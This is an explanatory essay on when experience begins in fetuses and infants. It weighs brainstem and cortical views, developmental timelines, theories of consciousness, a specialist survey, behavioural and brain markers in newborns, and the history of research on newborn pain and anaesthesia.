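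The recordings do not favour either view. Both sides agree that the cortex needs the brainstem, and the operation disconnects the two, so both views would predict sleep-like activity in the isolated hemisphere. Clear signs of experience there would have been a serious problem for the brainstem view.

### Children born with almost no cortex

In the opposite case, the brainstem works but the cortex is almost entirely missing. Children with *hydranencephaly* lose most of both hemispheres before birth, often because the blood supply is interrupted, and fluid fills the space. The brainstem and much of the thalamus usually survive. Many of the children die in infancy, but some live for years with good care.

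In 2004 Merker spent a week with five such children and their families. He reported that the children were awake and often alert, smiled and laughed, and fussed or cried when upset. They responded differently to familiar people and to strangers, and had favourite toys and tunes. Some acted to get what they wanted, for example by kicking hanging objects to make a noise or pressing a switch to start a toy. The neurologist Alan Shewmon and his colleagues had described similar children in 1999. Sal-Sarria and colleagues cite both reports as evidence that feeling does not need a cortex.

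One objection is that most of these children have some cortex left, which might explain what they can do. Merker replied that the surviving pieces usually lie in the visual areas at the back of the head, while the areas for hearing are mostly missing. Yet the children tend to hear better than they see, the reverse of what we would expect if the remaining cortex were responsible.

Another objection is that the children's behaviour could be automatic. A cry is not always proof of feeling, and the parents and researchers who interpreted the behaviour knew the children well or hoped to find signs of awareness. But choosing a tune and learning to use a switch are harder to explain as automatic than crying is. If fixing the eyes on an object is enough for an adult to count as minimally conscious, it is inconsistent to reject much richer behaviour in these children because of a brain scan. Otherwise,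 we would have to accept that some behaviour doctors count as a sign of awareness can occur without it, which would also cast doubt on the adult diagnosis.

*Is the brainstem conscious?* (2019), a blog post by SelfAwarePatterns, quotes a question that the neuroscientist Anton Coenen put to Merker, "But what kind of consciousness is this?" Merker meant experience, not just wakefulness, which nobody would dispute. Enjoying a tune would be an experience, however simple. The post also notes that rats without a cortex keep many other parts of the cerebrum. The children may likewise keep a thalamus, so any feelings they have may not come from the brainstem alone. A brain that develops without a cortex may also organise itself differently, in which case these children show what a brainstem can do but not what it does in other people.

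The children are the best evidence for the brainstem view, and they make it unsafe to assume that someone without a working cortex feels nothing. The evidence is thin, but it would be much stronger if people watching silent films of a child, without knowing what was playing, could tell when she was hearing her favourite tune.

### What forms before, around and after 24 weeks

Different parts of the developing brain matter under the cortical and brainstem views. The brainstem dates below come mainly from Sal-Sarria and colleagues, and the cortical dates mainly from Lagercrantz and Changeux.

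| Week of pregnancy | Brainstem | Thalamus and cortex |
|---|---|---|
| 6–12 | The first neurons of the activating system appear, and some begin to send fibres upwards | The cortex has barely begun to form |
| 12–16 | Spontaneous electrical activity increases | Fibres from the thalamus grow towards the cortex and stop just beneath it |
| 19–24 | The periaqueductal grey has receptors for several chemical messengers | The fibres wait in the subplate, a temporary layer below the cortex |
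| 24–28 | The activating system's basic organisation is in place, and its fibres are gaining insulation | The fibres grow into the cortex, which begins to respond to sound at about 26 weeks |
| 28–35 | Active and quiet sleep alternate in a regular cycle | The rhythms of the two hemispheres begin to synchronise at about 34 weeks |
| Around 40 (birth) | Structure largely complete | The fibres have reached their final layer, but most cortical wiring still lacks insulation |

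Cabral-Calderin, Hechavarria and Melloni (2025), in *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness*, put the formation of thalamocortical connections at around week 25 and note that many researchers consider it a foundational step. On the cortical view, this is roughly the earliest a fetus could have the capacity for experience, but the capacity may not arrive then. The first responses in the cortex are slow and confined to its deep layers, and the long-range connections that global workspace theory requires form about ten weeks later.

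The date of 24 weeks is also approximate, because the connections form gradually over several weeks. Before then, the waiting fibres already have a dense network of synapses in the subplate, which might pass some signals on to the cortex.

On the brainstem view, it matters much less that these connections form late. Researchers sometimes argue that a fetus cannot be conscious because the fibres in its cortex lack myelin, the fatty insulation that speeds up signals. Sal-Sarria and colleagues reply that the brainstem systems for feeling rely mainly on fibres with little or no myelin, even in adults.

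### Five views about when experience begins

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science divides current opinion into five views, according to when each says experience begins.

The *early prenatal* view holds that experience begins before 24 weeks. The philosopher Anna Ciaunica and her colleagues argue that experience is rooted in how the body senses and regulates itself, which begins in the womb. The encyclopedia also lists the philosopher Jonathan Birch here, though he argues only that experience this early is a realistic enough possibility to justify precautions. The early prenatal view requires the brainstem or midbrain to be sufficient for experience, but accepting that does not establish when experience begins. Sal-Sarria and colleagues think that feeling arises in the brainstem, yet they see no behavioural evidence of mental activity before week 12 and only weak physiological evidence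 by week 15.

They instead defend the *late prenatal* view and favour the third trimester, from about 28 weeks. By then the fetus has organised cycles of sleep and waking and withdraws from unpleasant stimuli. Even earlier, a fetus gradually stops reacting to a repeated vibration and reacts again when the stimulus changes. Someone who holds the cortical view can accept the same date, because the thalamocortical connections are in place by then. The argument's weakness is that simple nervous systems also learn to ignore repeated stimuli, and adults learn many things unconsciously.

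Hugo Lagercrantz, a Swedish paediatrician, thinks that experience begins at birth, because the fetus is almost continuously asleep and partly sedated. He and the neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux point to low oxygen in fetal blood and to two substances from the placenta, the anaesthetic steroid pregnanolone and the sleep-inducing prostaglandin D2. When researchers pinched fetal sheep to try to wake them, the sheep became less active. Birth removes the placenta, exposes the baby to cold, light and touch, and triggers a surge of stress hormones. In newborn rats, the turnover of noradrenaline in the brain rises two- to threefold. A human newborn typically stays awake for about two hours after birth.

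This argument is more convincing about wakefulness than about experience. Adults usually have experiences in REM sleep, so a fetus that spends much of its time in active sleep could too, though nobody knows whether a brain that has never been awake can dream. Sal-Sarria and colleagues object that the fetus responds to stimuli, and shows structured brain activity, well before birth. Lagercrantz and Changeux accept that a preterm baby outside the womb can have a minimal level of consciousness, which they compare to that of a rat or mouse, though perhaps not before 26 weeks. Their account implies that the capacity for experience forms before full term, but that the womb normally prevents the fetus from using it.

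On the *early postnatal* view, experience begins in the first six months after birth. The encyclopedia lists the French developmental neuroscientist Ghislaine Dehaene-Lambertz as a proponent. Proponents argue that the brain responses that accompany conscious perception in adults take several months to mature. Someone could reply that a slow or weak response might accompany a simple experience, and that adult responses may reflect attention or memory as well as experience.

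On the *late postnatal* view, experience begins more than six months after birth. Josef Perner and Zoltan Dienes (2003) asked when children first do things that seem to require awareness in adults, such as communicating in words, controlling their actions deliberately and remembering events. They also asked when children can first have the simplest thoughts about their own mental states. Their tentative answer was between 12 and 15 months. This is good evidence about when children acquire these abilities, but it shows when experience begins only if experience requires them. Henry Molaison's case suggests that experience does not require lasting memories of events.

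### Predictions from theories of consciousness

Most theories of consciousness allow several of these dates, depending on how their supporters fill in the details.

| Theory | Reading on which newborns have experience | Reading on which they may not |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated information | Any brain that integrates information as a whole has some experience | The newborn brain might not yet form a single integrated whole |
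| Global workspace | A simple workspace with weak, slow signals is enough | The frontal and parietal network must work much as it does in adults |
| Recurrent processing | Some feedback within sensory areas is enough | Feedback must be mature, which may take six or seven months |
| Higher-order | Babies can represent their own states without concepts, or with very simple ones | The person must have concepts of mental states |

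Researchers have applied global workspace theory to infants with different results. Lagercrantz and Changeux use it to argue that newborns have basic consciousness. Sid Kouider and colleagues, also using the theory, looked for a late brain wave that accompanies conscious perception in adults and found a weaker, slower version in infants from five months old. Passos-Ferreira concludes that the theory's prediction for newborns is unclear. She cites evidence that a similar wave can occur in comatose patients and be absent in conscious adults. If so, the age at which the wave appears may be weak evidence of when experience begins.

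The evidence on recurrent processing is just as hard to interpret. When one image quickly follows another, adults often fail to see the first. On this theory, this happens because the second image interferes with feedback from the first. Babies younger than about seven months seem to perceive the first image anyway, and the encyclopedia treats this as a sign that they lack mature feedback and so may lack conscious vision. But since the babies were detecting more than adults do, it is at least as reasonable to conclude that they saw the image and that seeing does not require this kind of feedback.

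Higher-order theorists disagree about whether babies have experience. Peter Carruthers accepts that they probably don't, because they have no concepts of their own mental states. He suggests that we believe otherwise because we imagine ourselves in their place, and what we imagine is a conscious experience. Rocco Gennaro replies that infants have simple concepts of mental states, some of them innate. Uriah Kriegel replies that a mental state can represent itself without concepts.

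First-order theories drop this requirement. Michael Tye's version requires, among other things, that information be available to guide action. Newborns seem to meet this condition, since they refuse to suck when the milk is too hot. Panpsychists, who think that some fundamental physical things have experience, find it easy to believe that babies do, but their view leaves open when a baby's own experience begins.

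Passos-Ferreira argues that most theories allow for newborn consciousness and that the more demanding ones are implausible for independent reasons. The second point is stronger. The number of theories that allow for newborn consciousness is weak evidence because the theories may be false, and relying on it risks circularity. Some higher-order theorists have adjusted their accounts to avoid denying experience to babies, so their prediction that newborns have experience gives us no new reason to believe it.

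### What specialists believe

For *A survey of views about infant consciousness* (2026), Claudia Passos-Ferreira and David Chalmers surveyed people registered for two 2025 conferences, one on infant consciousness in New York and the annual meeting of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness in Crete. Of the 247 respondents, 75% held that newborns are conscious. The largest group, 44%, thought that experience first develops before birth, at around 24 weeks of gestation or later.

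| When experience begins | All (247) | Neuroscientists (77) | Had written about infants (55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 24 weeks | 13% | 12% | 5% |
| Around or after 24 weeks, before birth | 44% | 38% | 45% |
| At birth | 10% | 13% | 18% |
| In the first six months | 13% | 14% | 18% |
| After six months | 6% | 9% | 5% |
| Agnostic or other | 14% | 14% | 7% |

About 66% of respondents chose birth or an earlier date, fewer than the 75% who said that newborns are conscious. The gap may come from respondents who were sure about newborns but not about the date, or who thought that experience begins in the first few weeks. Neuroscientists were less likely to say that newborns are conscious (66%) than psychologists (79%) or philosophers (83%), though the difference was not statistically significant.

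The survey also asked which part of the brain is the main basis of infant consciousness, and allowed more than one answer. Of the respondents, 42% chose sensory cortex, 28% subcortical systems and 22% frontal cortex, while 42% said they were agnostic. "Subcortical systems" includes more than the brainstem, but the result suggests that a sizeable minority of these specialists do not think a baby's experience depends mainly on the cortex.

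Only about one in five people registered for the conferences responded, and those most interested in infants, or most confident that babies have experience, may have been more likely to respond. Most respondents were Western academics, and the survey was not designed to reach the doctors and nurses who look after newborns. Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers defined "consciousness" but not "self-consciousness", "markers" or the theories, so people may have understood some questions differently. Only 34 respondents had written about both infants and consciousness. Of those, 27 said that newborns are conscious, but they had the same incomplete evidence as everyone else.

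## Behavioural and brain evidence from newborns

For *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers also asked what is the best guide to a baby's experience. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 60% chose behaviour, 59% brain measurements and 30% theories of consciousness. Much of what newborns do looks like conscious behaviour, but researchers can explain most of it without assuming that newborns have experiences.

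### What newborns do

Within minutes of birth, babies turn their eyes and heads further to follow a drawing of a face than a drawing with the same features jumbled. They also recognise their mother's voice. In 1980 Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer gave babies less than three days old a dummy connected to a tape player. The babies heard either their own mother or another woman reading a story, depending on how long they paused between bursts of sucking, and most changed their pauses to hear their mother.

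*Typical and disrupted brain circuitry for conscious awareness*, a 2022 paper by Huiqing Hu, Rhodri Cusack and Lorina Naci, lists more abilities of this kind. Within a day of birth, babies can tell their own crying from another baby's, and at two days they can tell a happy face from a disgusted one. Diario de Navarra's *El cerebro del recién nacido reacciona más con el llanto* (2026) reports that newborns' brains react more strongly to other babies' cries than to speech.

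Hu, Cusack and Naci doubt that such abilities establish awareness. A baby may prefer her mother's voice only because it is familiar, and may react to the look of a disgusted face before any conscious processing. The preference for faces could come from a rule as simple as "look at patterns with more detail in the top half", which the upper brainstem might be able to apply without the cortex.

Babies learn their mother's voice before birth. *Animal welfare aspects in respect of the slaughter or killing*, a review about pregnant farm animals that also covers human research, describes a study in which fetal brains at 34 weeks responded differently to the mother's voice than to a stranger's. Babies also learn flavours before birth. Reissland (2026), in *Can We Talk About Fetal Consciousness?*, describes an experiment in which pregnant women swallowed capsules of powdered carrot or kale. On ultrasound,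 fetuses made more laughter-like faces after carrot and more cry-like faces after kale. About three weeks after birth, the babies reacted more favourably to the smell they had been exposed to in the womb.

Reissland also found that fetuses open their mouths before a hand arrives more often as they develop, with the proportion rising by about 8% each week between 24 and 36 weeks. She sees these findings as signs of "elements of conscious states", but says it is hard to tell an intended movement from a reflex. *Preparing for Life After Birth* takes the more cautious view that fetuses can learn and remember without conscious processing. That seems right, since even very simple nervous systems can learn.

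Imitation would be more impressive, because a baby who copies an adult's face has to match what she sees to movements of her own face, which she cannot see. In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies two to three weeks old stuck out their tongues and opened their mouths after an adult did. In 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 babies four times between one and nine weeks of age, using 11 gestures. The babies stuck out their tongues as often in response to other gestures as to a tongue. Supporters of newborn imitation have criticised the study's design, but the finding is consistent with young babies sticking out their tongues whenever something interests them.

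A lack of behaviour is also weak evidence that a baby has no experience. Nguyen and Novembre (2026), in *Development of auditory and spontaneous movement responses to music*, played children's songs and scrambled versions of them to 79 babies aged 3, 6 or 12 months. Even the youngest had stronger brain responses to the real songs, but only the 12-month-olds moved more to them. A baby's brain can therefore register a difference that her movements do not show. Frohlich and Bayne (2024), in *Markers of consciousness in infants*, point out that behaviour that would be good evidence of experience, such as deliberate action, requires control that young babies lack, and that what they can do, such as looking and crying, is uncertain evidence.

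### Faces shown for a fraction of a second

When researchers flash a face very briefly between patterned images, adults report seeing only the patterns. Early activity in the visual areas increases steadily the longer the face stays on screen. About 300 milliseconds after the face appears, a later wave spreads over much of the cortex, but only if the face was on screen long enough for people to begin to report seeing it. This wave is called the P300, and one part of it, the P3b, is the usual marker in global workspace theory.

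Scientific American's *When does consciousness emerge in babies?* describes how Kouider's team, whose 2013 experiment was discussed earlier under global workspace theory, looked for the same sudden change in 80 children aged 5, 12 or 15 months. The children wore electrode caps and watched faces that appeared for different lengths of time, with patterns to hide them. In all three age groups, a late wave of brain activity appeared once the face had been visible for long enough. It began after about 750 milliseconds in the older children and about 900 in the five-month-olds.

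The result is consistent with conscious seeing, but the wave could also mark the point at which a face begins to hold a baby's attention. In The Scientist's *Visual Consciousness Emerges*, the neuroscientist Victor Lamme said that the method might finally allow an objective check of whether people who cannot communicate have conscious sensations. This would work only if the late wave is a sign of experience in babies as well as in adults, which is an assumption of the experiment. The youngest children were five months old, so the experiment provides little evidence about newborns.

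### Tones that break a rule

Other researchers have tested newborns and fetuses with sequences of tones. In the adult version, each sequence has five tones, and the fifth may differ from the other four. This change breaks a *local* rule, and the brain reacts to it quickly, even in people who are probably unconscious.

Now suppose the listener hears the sequence "four low tones and a high one" many times, and then hears five low tones. Each tone in the new sequence matches the one before it, so no single tone is odd. The sequence breaks only the *global* rule set by the earlier sequences. To notice this, the listener's brain has to store the whole pattern and compare the new sequence with it.

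In *Can We Detect Consciousness in Newborn Infants?*, Passos-Ferreira notes that awake, attentive adults show a late P300 response when a global rule is broken, while sleeping, inattentive and comatose adults do not. According to *Multimodal Assessment of Consciousness with Brain-Computer Interfaces and Artificial Intelligence*, the global response is also more closely related to preserved consciousness in brain-injured patients than the local response.

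Three studies have found something similar early in life.

- In 2014 Anahita Basirat and colleagues recorded EEG from awake three-month-olds. Breaking either rule produced a late response, between 800 and 1,000 milliseconds.
- In 2020 Julia Moser and colleagues used MEG on babies in their first week. They found the late response to a broken global rule in babies whose heart rate varied a lot, which they treated as a sign of being awake.
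- In 2021 Moser's team placed sensors on the abdomens of pregnant women and recorded 56 fetuses between 25 and 40 weeks. Fetuses from about 35 weeks responded to a broken global rule.

One problem with the fetal result is that the fetuses responded to a broken global rule but not to a broken local one, although the local rule should be much easier. Frohlich and Bayne report an explanation from Ghislaine Dehaene-Lambertz, who worked on the newborn study: the fetuses may have heard each short sequence as one sound. An unusual sequence would then be a new sound after many identical ones, which a brain can register without experience. Moser calls the response a sign of a primary, sensory form of consciousness, but stresses that her work does not show that a fetus is conscious.

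The newborn result is harder to dismiss. Passos-Ferreira calls it significant evidence because nobody had observed an unconscious response to a broken global rule elsewhere. That claim was already doubtful in 2024, because Athina Tzovara and colleagues had reported such responses in 2015 in some patients who were comatose after a cardiac arrest, though critics questioned whether their design separated the two rules. *A Small Part of Your Brain May Still Be Listening Under Anesthesia* (Nield, 2026) describes recordings in which hippocampal cells of people under general anaesthesia processed speech as it happened and learned to recognise sounds. This doesn't prove that unconscious people can learn such things, since some anaesthetised patients do have experiences, but it makes it riskier to infer experience from a baby's response to a change in a pattern.

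### One face that hides the next

When adults look for two targets in a rapid stream of pictures, they often miss the second if it comes 200 to 500 milliseconds after the first. Psychologists call this the *attentional blink*. It happens in adults only if they consciously saw the first target, so finding it in babies would suggest that babies consciously see things too.

Hochmann and Kouider (2022) tracked where five-month-olds looked as faces appeared. The babies missed a second face even when it came 1,200 milliseconds after the first. Frohlich and Bayne note that this gap, called the attentional blink, lasts 200 milliseconds in adults and three-year-olds tested with the same procedure. Passos-Ferreira describes a study by Leroy and colleagues in which three-month-olds saw a teddy bear and then a face. While the babies were processing the bear, their pupils widened and their brains produced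 a late response.

Passos-Ferreira admits that there might be an attentional blink in unconscious perception, and that researchers disagree about whether babies under six months have a genuine one. The first doubt is more serious. A baby's visual system is slow, and any slow system that handles one thing at a time will miss what arrives in the meantime. A ticket barrier that takes a second to check each passenger holds up the next one without being aware of either. The adult blink is informative because adults can say whether they saw the first target. Without that report, the delay may or may not involve experience.

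### Pictures that babies detect and adults miss

The result most often cited against early experience comes from another kind of masking, in which four dots appear around an object and stay for a moment after it vanishes. Adults often report seeing only the dots. In 2021 Yusuke Nakashima and colleagues tested babies aged three to eight months. Those under about seven months still detected the object, while the older ones, like adults, missed it. Another form of masking, in which a second shape fits closely around the outline of the first, does not work on babies under six months.

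This finding is the basis for the argument, described earlier, that young babies lack the feedback that recurrent processing theory requires for conscious vision. Masking is thought to work by disrupting that feedback.

The babies may see without such feedback, in which case the theory is false. Passos-Ferreira raises another possibility, that there are two kinds of feedback, as Lamme and two colleagues had suggested. Signals that stay within the visual areas would be enough for seeing, and masking would disrupt only the later signals from frontal and parietal areas. Young babies might have the first kind but not yet the second. She admits this is somewhat speculative.

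It does, however, fit Kouider's experiment. In that study, patterned images hid very briefly shown faces from five-month-olds, or at least prevented the late wave, so some masks work at an age when the four dots do not. Nakashima's result is therefore evidence about one kind of feedback, and it does not justify concluding that young babies see nothing. It also concerns only vision. Hearing is more mature at birth, so a newborn could consciously hear her mother even if she could not consciously see her.

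### Brain networks at birth

Hu, Cusack and Naci asked whether newborns have the brain organisation that seems to accompany consciousness in adults. They presented no stimuli to the babies and concentrated on three networks. The default mode network is active at rest, the dorsal attention network directs attention outwards, and the executive control network helps with planning. In healthy adults, the default mode network tends to be quiet while the dorsal attention network is active, and vice versa. This relationship disappears under deep anaesthesia and in unresponsive wakefulness.

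The researchers used 15-minute fMRI recordings from a large British project. They chose 19 brain regions that belong to the three networks in adults and measured how closely activity in each region rose and fell with activity in the others.

| Group | Number | Three distinct networks | Default mode and attention networks take turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born at full term | 282 | Yes | Yes |
| Born preterm, scanned at around 41 weeks | 73 | Yes, but less cohesive | Yes |
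| Born preterm, scanned at around 35 weeks | 73 | Only the attention network | No |
| Adults aged 22–36 | 176 | Yes | Yes |

The answer was "yes", and the samples are large for research on newborns, but the babies still differed greatly from the adults. When the researchers grouped regions only by how similar their activity was, the adults' regions separated clearly into the three networks, while the newborns' regions were mixed together. "Taking turns" meant only that activity in the two networks was less closely linked than activity in the other pairs of networks.

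Earlier studies have had conflicting results, and one that used recordings from the same project found no complete default mode network. Hu, Cusack and Naci suggest that this was because that study had a computer find the networks without specifying them in advance. Their own method is more sensitive, but it tests for the adult arrangement and may miss one found only in babies. In a study of 51 newborns, the default mode and attention networks did not alternate in activity at birth but did so at one year.

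The babies were also asleep in the scanner, as is usual in this project. *Altered brain state dynamics between preterm and term-born infants* raises the possibility that one of the patterns seen in newborns reflects drowsiness or the stage of sleep. The results can therefore be evidence about whether the babies were capable of experience, but not about whether they were having any. Even the evidence about capacity is suggestive at best, because the default mode network can be active without consciousness, and people can be conscious when it is inactive.

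Scientific American reports that Naci's team has since found another feature of adult brains in newborns, a *small-world* network. In such a network, most regions connect mainly to their neighbours, but a few long links let information travel quickly between any two regions. Full-term newborns had this arrangement, and most babies born at 32 to 35 weeks had a less developed form of it. Many efficient networks, including power grids, are also small-world, so this feature alone is weak evidence of experience.

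### Complexity before and after birth

In adults, PCI has the best record of any marker, but for ethical reasons researchers do not apply the magnetic pulses it relies on to very young brains. Frohlich and Bayne propose using sounds or other stimuli instead and measuring the complexity of the response. Nobody has yet done this with recordings from enough places on the head to calculate a real equivalent of PCI.

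The results so far go in opposite directions. The complexity of *spontaneous* brain activity, which occurs without any stimulus, rises around the time of birth. It is also generally higher in active sleep than in quiet sleep, just as adults' brain activity is more complex in REM than in deep NREM sleep. In *Integrated information in the EEG of preterm infants*, Isler, Stark and colleagues (2018) calculated a version of Φ, the measure from integrated information theory. Φ differed between waking, REM sleep and NREM sleep. It mostly increased with age, and increased more in babies who took part in a programme of close contact with their families.

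But when Frohlich's team measured the response to *sounds*, complexity fell as fetuses and newborns got older, most clearly in male fetuses. Hardly anyone believes that a fetus close to birth is less likely to have experiences than a younger one, which is what the fall would imply if it were interpreted as in adults. A likelier explanation is that an immature brain responds to a sound in a disorderly way, and the response becomes more regular as the wiring improves. The recordings also followed a single signal over time, so they could not show whether the response spread to distant areas, which PCI depends on. Frohlich and Bayne say that further studies must resolve the discrepancy before complexity can be used as evidence for or against experience in babies.

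### Why adult markers may mislead

Some markers of experience may be unreliable even in adults. Michael Pitts and colleagues found that a shape people could see produced a late brain wave, the P3b, only when the shape mattered to their task. The wave may therefore reflect what people do with an experience, such as preparing to report it. *Towards a bridge between intracerebral and surface EEG signatures of conscious report* describes a rival marker, an earlier wave at the back of the head about 200 milliseconds after a picture appears. If experience goes with the earlier wave, studies that looked for a late wave in babies were looking for the wrong marker.

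Babies do not prepare to report what they perceive, so something else must produce their late brain waves. The waves could reflect attention, memory updating or experience.

Infants' brain signals are also slow, mainly because most of their long nerve fibres still lack insulation. The late wave comes at 300 milliseconds in adults, 750 in one-year-olds and up to 1,000 in three-month-olds. We should expect some delay, but no one can say in advance how long it should be. Researchers who accept any slow wave within about a second are more likely to find one, whether or not it has the same function as the adult wave.

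*The functional foetal brain*, a 2026 review that combined the results of many studies, found that light shone at the mother's abdomen activated only frontal regions of the fetal brain, whereas adults respond to light first at the back of the cortex. Because the fetal brain handles light so differently, it is hard to know what the presence or absence of an adult pattern of activity there would mean.

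### Learning in sleeping infants

The argument from tone sequences is that a brain can hold a pattern over time and detect a departure from it only if the person is conscious. Taga (2008) reports an experiment on sleeping three-month-olds that casts doubt on this argument. The researchers used light to track blood oxygen in the cortex. One set of beeps always came before a woman's voice, and another set never did. Early in the session, frontal areas became more active after the beeps that predicted the voice. Later, an area where the temporal and parietal lobes meet also became more active after these beeps, before the voice began. When the voice followed the beeps only half the time, the beeps produced no such activity.

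The sleeping babies' brains had therefore learned that one sound leads to another, kept track of this across a delay, and prepared for the second sound. Some newborns may also make predictions during sleep. *Evidence of Top‐Down Sensory Prediction in Neonates Within 2 Days of Birth* reports that sleeping newborns' brains can use a sound to predict a visual stimulus. To check that a newborn's visual cortex does not respond to every sound, the researchers tested 16 more babies, aged 9 to 55 hours, with sounds that did not predict a visual stimulus.

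So a baby's brain can anticipate events without waking awareness. The sleeping babies may still have had experiences, such as dreams. But if a sleeping baby can anticipate events without any experience, an awake baby might be able to as well.

Sleep weakens or abolishes some responses. *The origins of time*, a review of how infants predict when things will happen, cites a study in which babies' brains reacted to a mistimed sound only when the babies were awake. *Cross-paradigm fNIRS brain activity in 1-month-old infants* reports on 181 sleeping babies in The Gambia and 58 in Britain, whose brains responded less and less to a repeated sound but did not respond more to a new one. Responses that occur only in waking babies are better candidates for markers of experience, though a baby's brain differs between sleep and waking in many other ways.

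### Weighing several markers together

No single result here establishes that newborns have experiences. Frohlich and Bayne propose looking for a cluster of markers that work in adults and appear at about the same age in babies. They weigh a marker that is present by its specificity and one that is absent by its sensitivity. Speech is not a sensitive marker, so babies' inability to speak doesn't count against their having experiences.

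Their cluster includes the results on networks, tones and the attentional blink, and adds two more. The first is voluntary attention. By four months, babies can resist looking at a flash if they have learned that something more attractive will appear elsewhere. The second is the *McGurk effect*, in which a person who is played the sound "ba" while watching lips say "ga" seems to hear "da". In adults, the effect disappears when experimenters prevent them from consciously seeing the lips.

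| Marker | Youngest age with positive evidence |
|---|---|
| Adult-like networks | Birth; signs of the default mode network at 37 weeks of pregnancy |
| Response to a broken global rule | First week; disputed evidence from 35 weeks of pregnancy |
| Self-directed attention | About 4 months |
| McGurk effect | 5 months; less consistently at 4 months |
| Attentional blink | 5 months |

Frohlich and Bayne conclude that infants are likely to have experience by five months, if not earlier. They think it plausible that babies have at least brief periods of it from birth or soon after, but none of the behavioural markers in their cluster has yet been found in newborns. For a baby on her first day, the cluster therefore consists of brain networks measured in sleeping infants and a response to tones in some newborns.

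The method works best if the markers fail for different reasons. Suppose that four markers each appear in 90% of babies who have experience and 30% of those who do not, and that we start with a 50% chance that babies of a certain age have it. If one marker appears, the probability rises to 75%. If all four appear and their errors are independent, it rises to about 99%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the markers share a flaw, and that all four would appear in any maturing brain, with or without experience. The probability falls to about 87%. If the chance of a shared flaw is 30%, it falls to about 71%. (All these numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.)

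The markers could plausibly share a flaw, because a baby's whole brain is maturing at once. Several abilities can appear at around the same age simply because better wiring allows all of them. Appearing at that age is not enough to make something a marker of experience, since babies also get their first teeth at about six months.

Frohlich and Bayne say that their markers, taken together, don't favour any theory of consciousness, but this is only partly true. The research on networks, global rules and late waves draws largely on global workspace theory, and every marker in the table depends on the cortex. Someone who thinks that feeling arises in the brainstem would expect the whole cluster to appear long after experience begins. All of the markers come from research on adults.

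An additional marker would therefore help most if it were unlike the others. Frohlich and Bayne mention one candidate, a "sniff test" that checks whether a person's breathing changes in response to smells. Researchers have proposed it for brain-injured adults. Newborns could also take it, since they already prefer the smell of their mother's breast and the test doesn't require them to see well, understand words or control their hands.

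## Pain in newborns and unresponsive patients

Most of the tests on newborns described so far use sights and sounds, but people who look after babies are usually more concerned with whether the babies feel pain.

*Nociception* is the detection of harmful stimuli and the transmission of signals about them. *Pain* is what the person feels. The International Association for the Study of Pain defines it as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" linked to actual or possible damage to the body, or resembling one that is. The association adds that people who cannot communicate may still be in pain. Nociception can also occur without pain. For example, a man whose spinal cord has been cut may pull his foot away from a pin he cannot feel. Similarly, when a baby pulls her foot away from a heel prick, the movement alone does not show that she feels pain.

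### Surgery with little or no anaesthesia

Fernández-Fontecha (2025), in *Infant Pain Denial*, traces the belief that babies feel no pain through child study, behavioural psychology and paediatrics between 1890 and 1950. Surgeons still acted on this belief decades later. One common operation on preterm babies closes the ductus arteriosus, a blood vessel near the heart that should close by itself after birth. *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* cites a report from the 1980s in which 77% of newborns having this operation received only a muscle relaxant, sometimes with nitrous oxide. A muscle relaxant paralyses the baby but does not relieve pain, and nitrous oxide is a weak anaesthetic.

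Doctors gave several reasons for this practice. Anand and Hickey (1988) examined most of them in *Pain and Its Effects in the Human Neonate and Fetus*, a review first published in 1987.

Many of a newborn's nerve fibres lack myelin, but doctors were wrong to conclude from this that her nerves were too immature for pain. Even in adults, the fibres that carry pain signals have little or no myelin. Signals move more slowly along a baby's nerves, but they also have a shorter distance to travel.

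Others held that a baby's reactions were only reflexes. Researchers in the 1940s reported that newborns responded to pinpricks with diffuse body movements, and took this to mean that the cortex was not involved. Later observations were harder to explain as reflexes. In one randomised study, 90% of babies circumcised without an anaesthetic had altered patterns of sleep and alertness for more than 22 hours, compared with 16% of uncircumcised babies. A similar study found no such changes in babies who had received a local anaesthetic.

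Some surgical patients signal that they are in pain and remember none of it afterwards, so a baby's inability to remember an operation is not evidence that she felt nothing.

The most reasonable concern was that opioids can stop a small baby breathing. That risk is a reason to dose carefully, but it has no bearing on whether babies feel pain. The evidence for the danger was also weakening, since Robinson and Gregory had shown in 1981 that fentanyl, a strong opioid, could be used safely in preterm babies having the ductus operation.

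### The trials by Anand and colleagues

In *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery* (1987), Kanwaljeet Anand, a paediatric anaesthetist, and his colleagues gave 16 babies nitrous oxide and a muscle relaxant for the ductus operation, and gave eight of them fentanyl as well. The babies without fentanyl had higher levels of stress hormones such as adrenaline for up to 24 hours. Those who received it needed less help from a ventilator afterwards and had fewer problems with circulation and metabolism. The team also tested the anaesthetic gas halothane in 36 newborns having other operations, and it too reduced the stress response. Under minimal anaesthesia, newborns' stress responses were three to five times as large as adults' but did not last as long.

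These results were a good reason to give babies anaesthetics, but they do not prove that the babies had been in pain. The body can release stress hormones without any experience, and an anaesthetic that blocks nociception will reduce them whether or not the baby feels anything. When surgeons remove organs from a brain-dead donor, the donor's heart rate and blood pressure can rise at the first cut, because the spinal cord still works. Anand and Hickey acknowledged that none of their data showed whether newborns experience pain as older children and adults do, but argued that humane considerations should apply to newborns as forcefully as to anyone else.

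Andersen (2020), in *To know where we came from*, credits Jill Lawson as much as research with changing practice. Her premature son Jeffrey had heart surgery without anaesthesia and later died, and she made his case public and campaigned for change. Specialist opinion changed quickly. According to *Neonatal pain perception, management and review of practises among medical workers*, 13% of paediatric anaesthetists in an early British survey thought that newborns felt no pain, and in a survey seven years later none did.

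### Newborn and adult brains compared

By the 2010s researchers could look for signs of pain in the brain. In *fMRI reveals neural activity overlap between adult and infant pain* (2015), Goksan, Hartley and colleagues pressed a blunt-tipped probe against the feet of ten adults and ten babies less than a week old. The adults mostly described the feeling as pricking or sharp. Twenty brain regions became more active in the adults, and 18 of them also became more active in the babies. Those 18 included the anterior cingulate cortex, whose activity in adults closely follows how unpleasant a pain feels. The other two were the amygdala, which helps to attach fear to events, and the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps to judge how good or bad something is.

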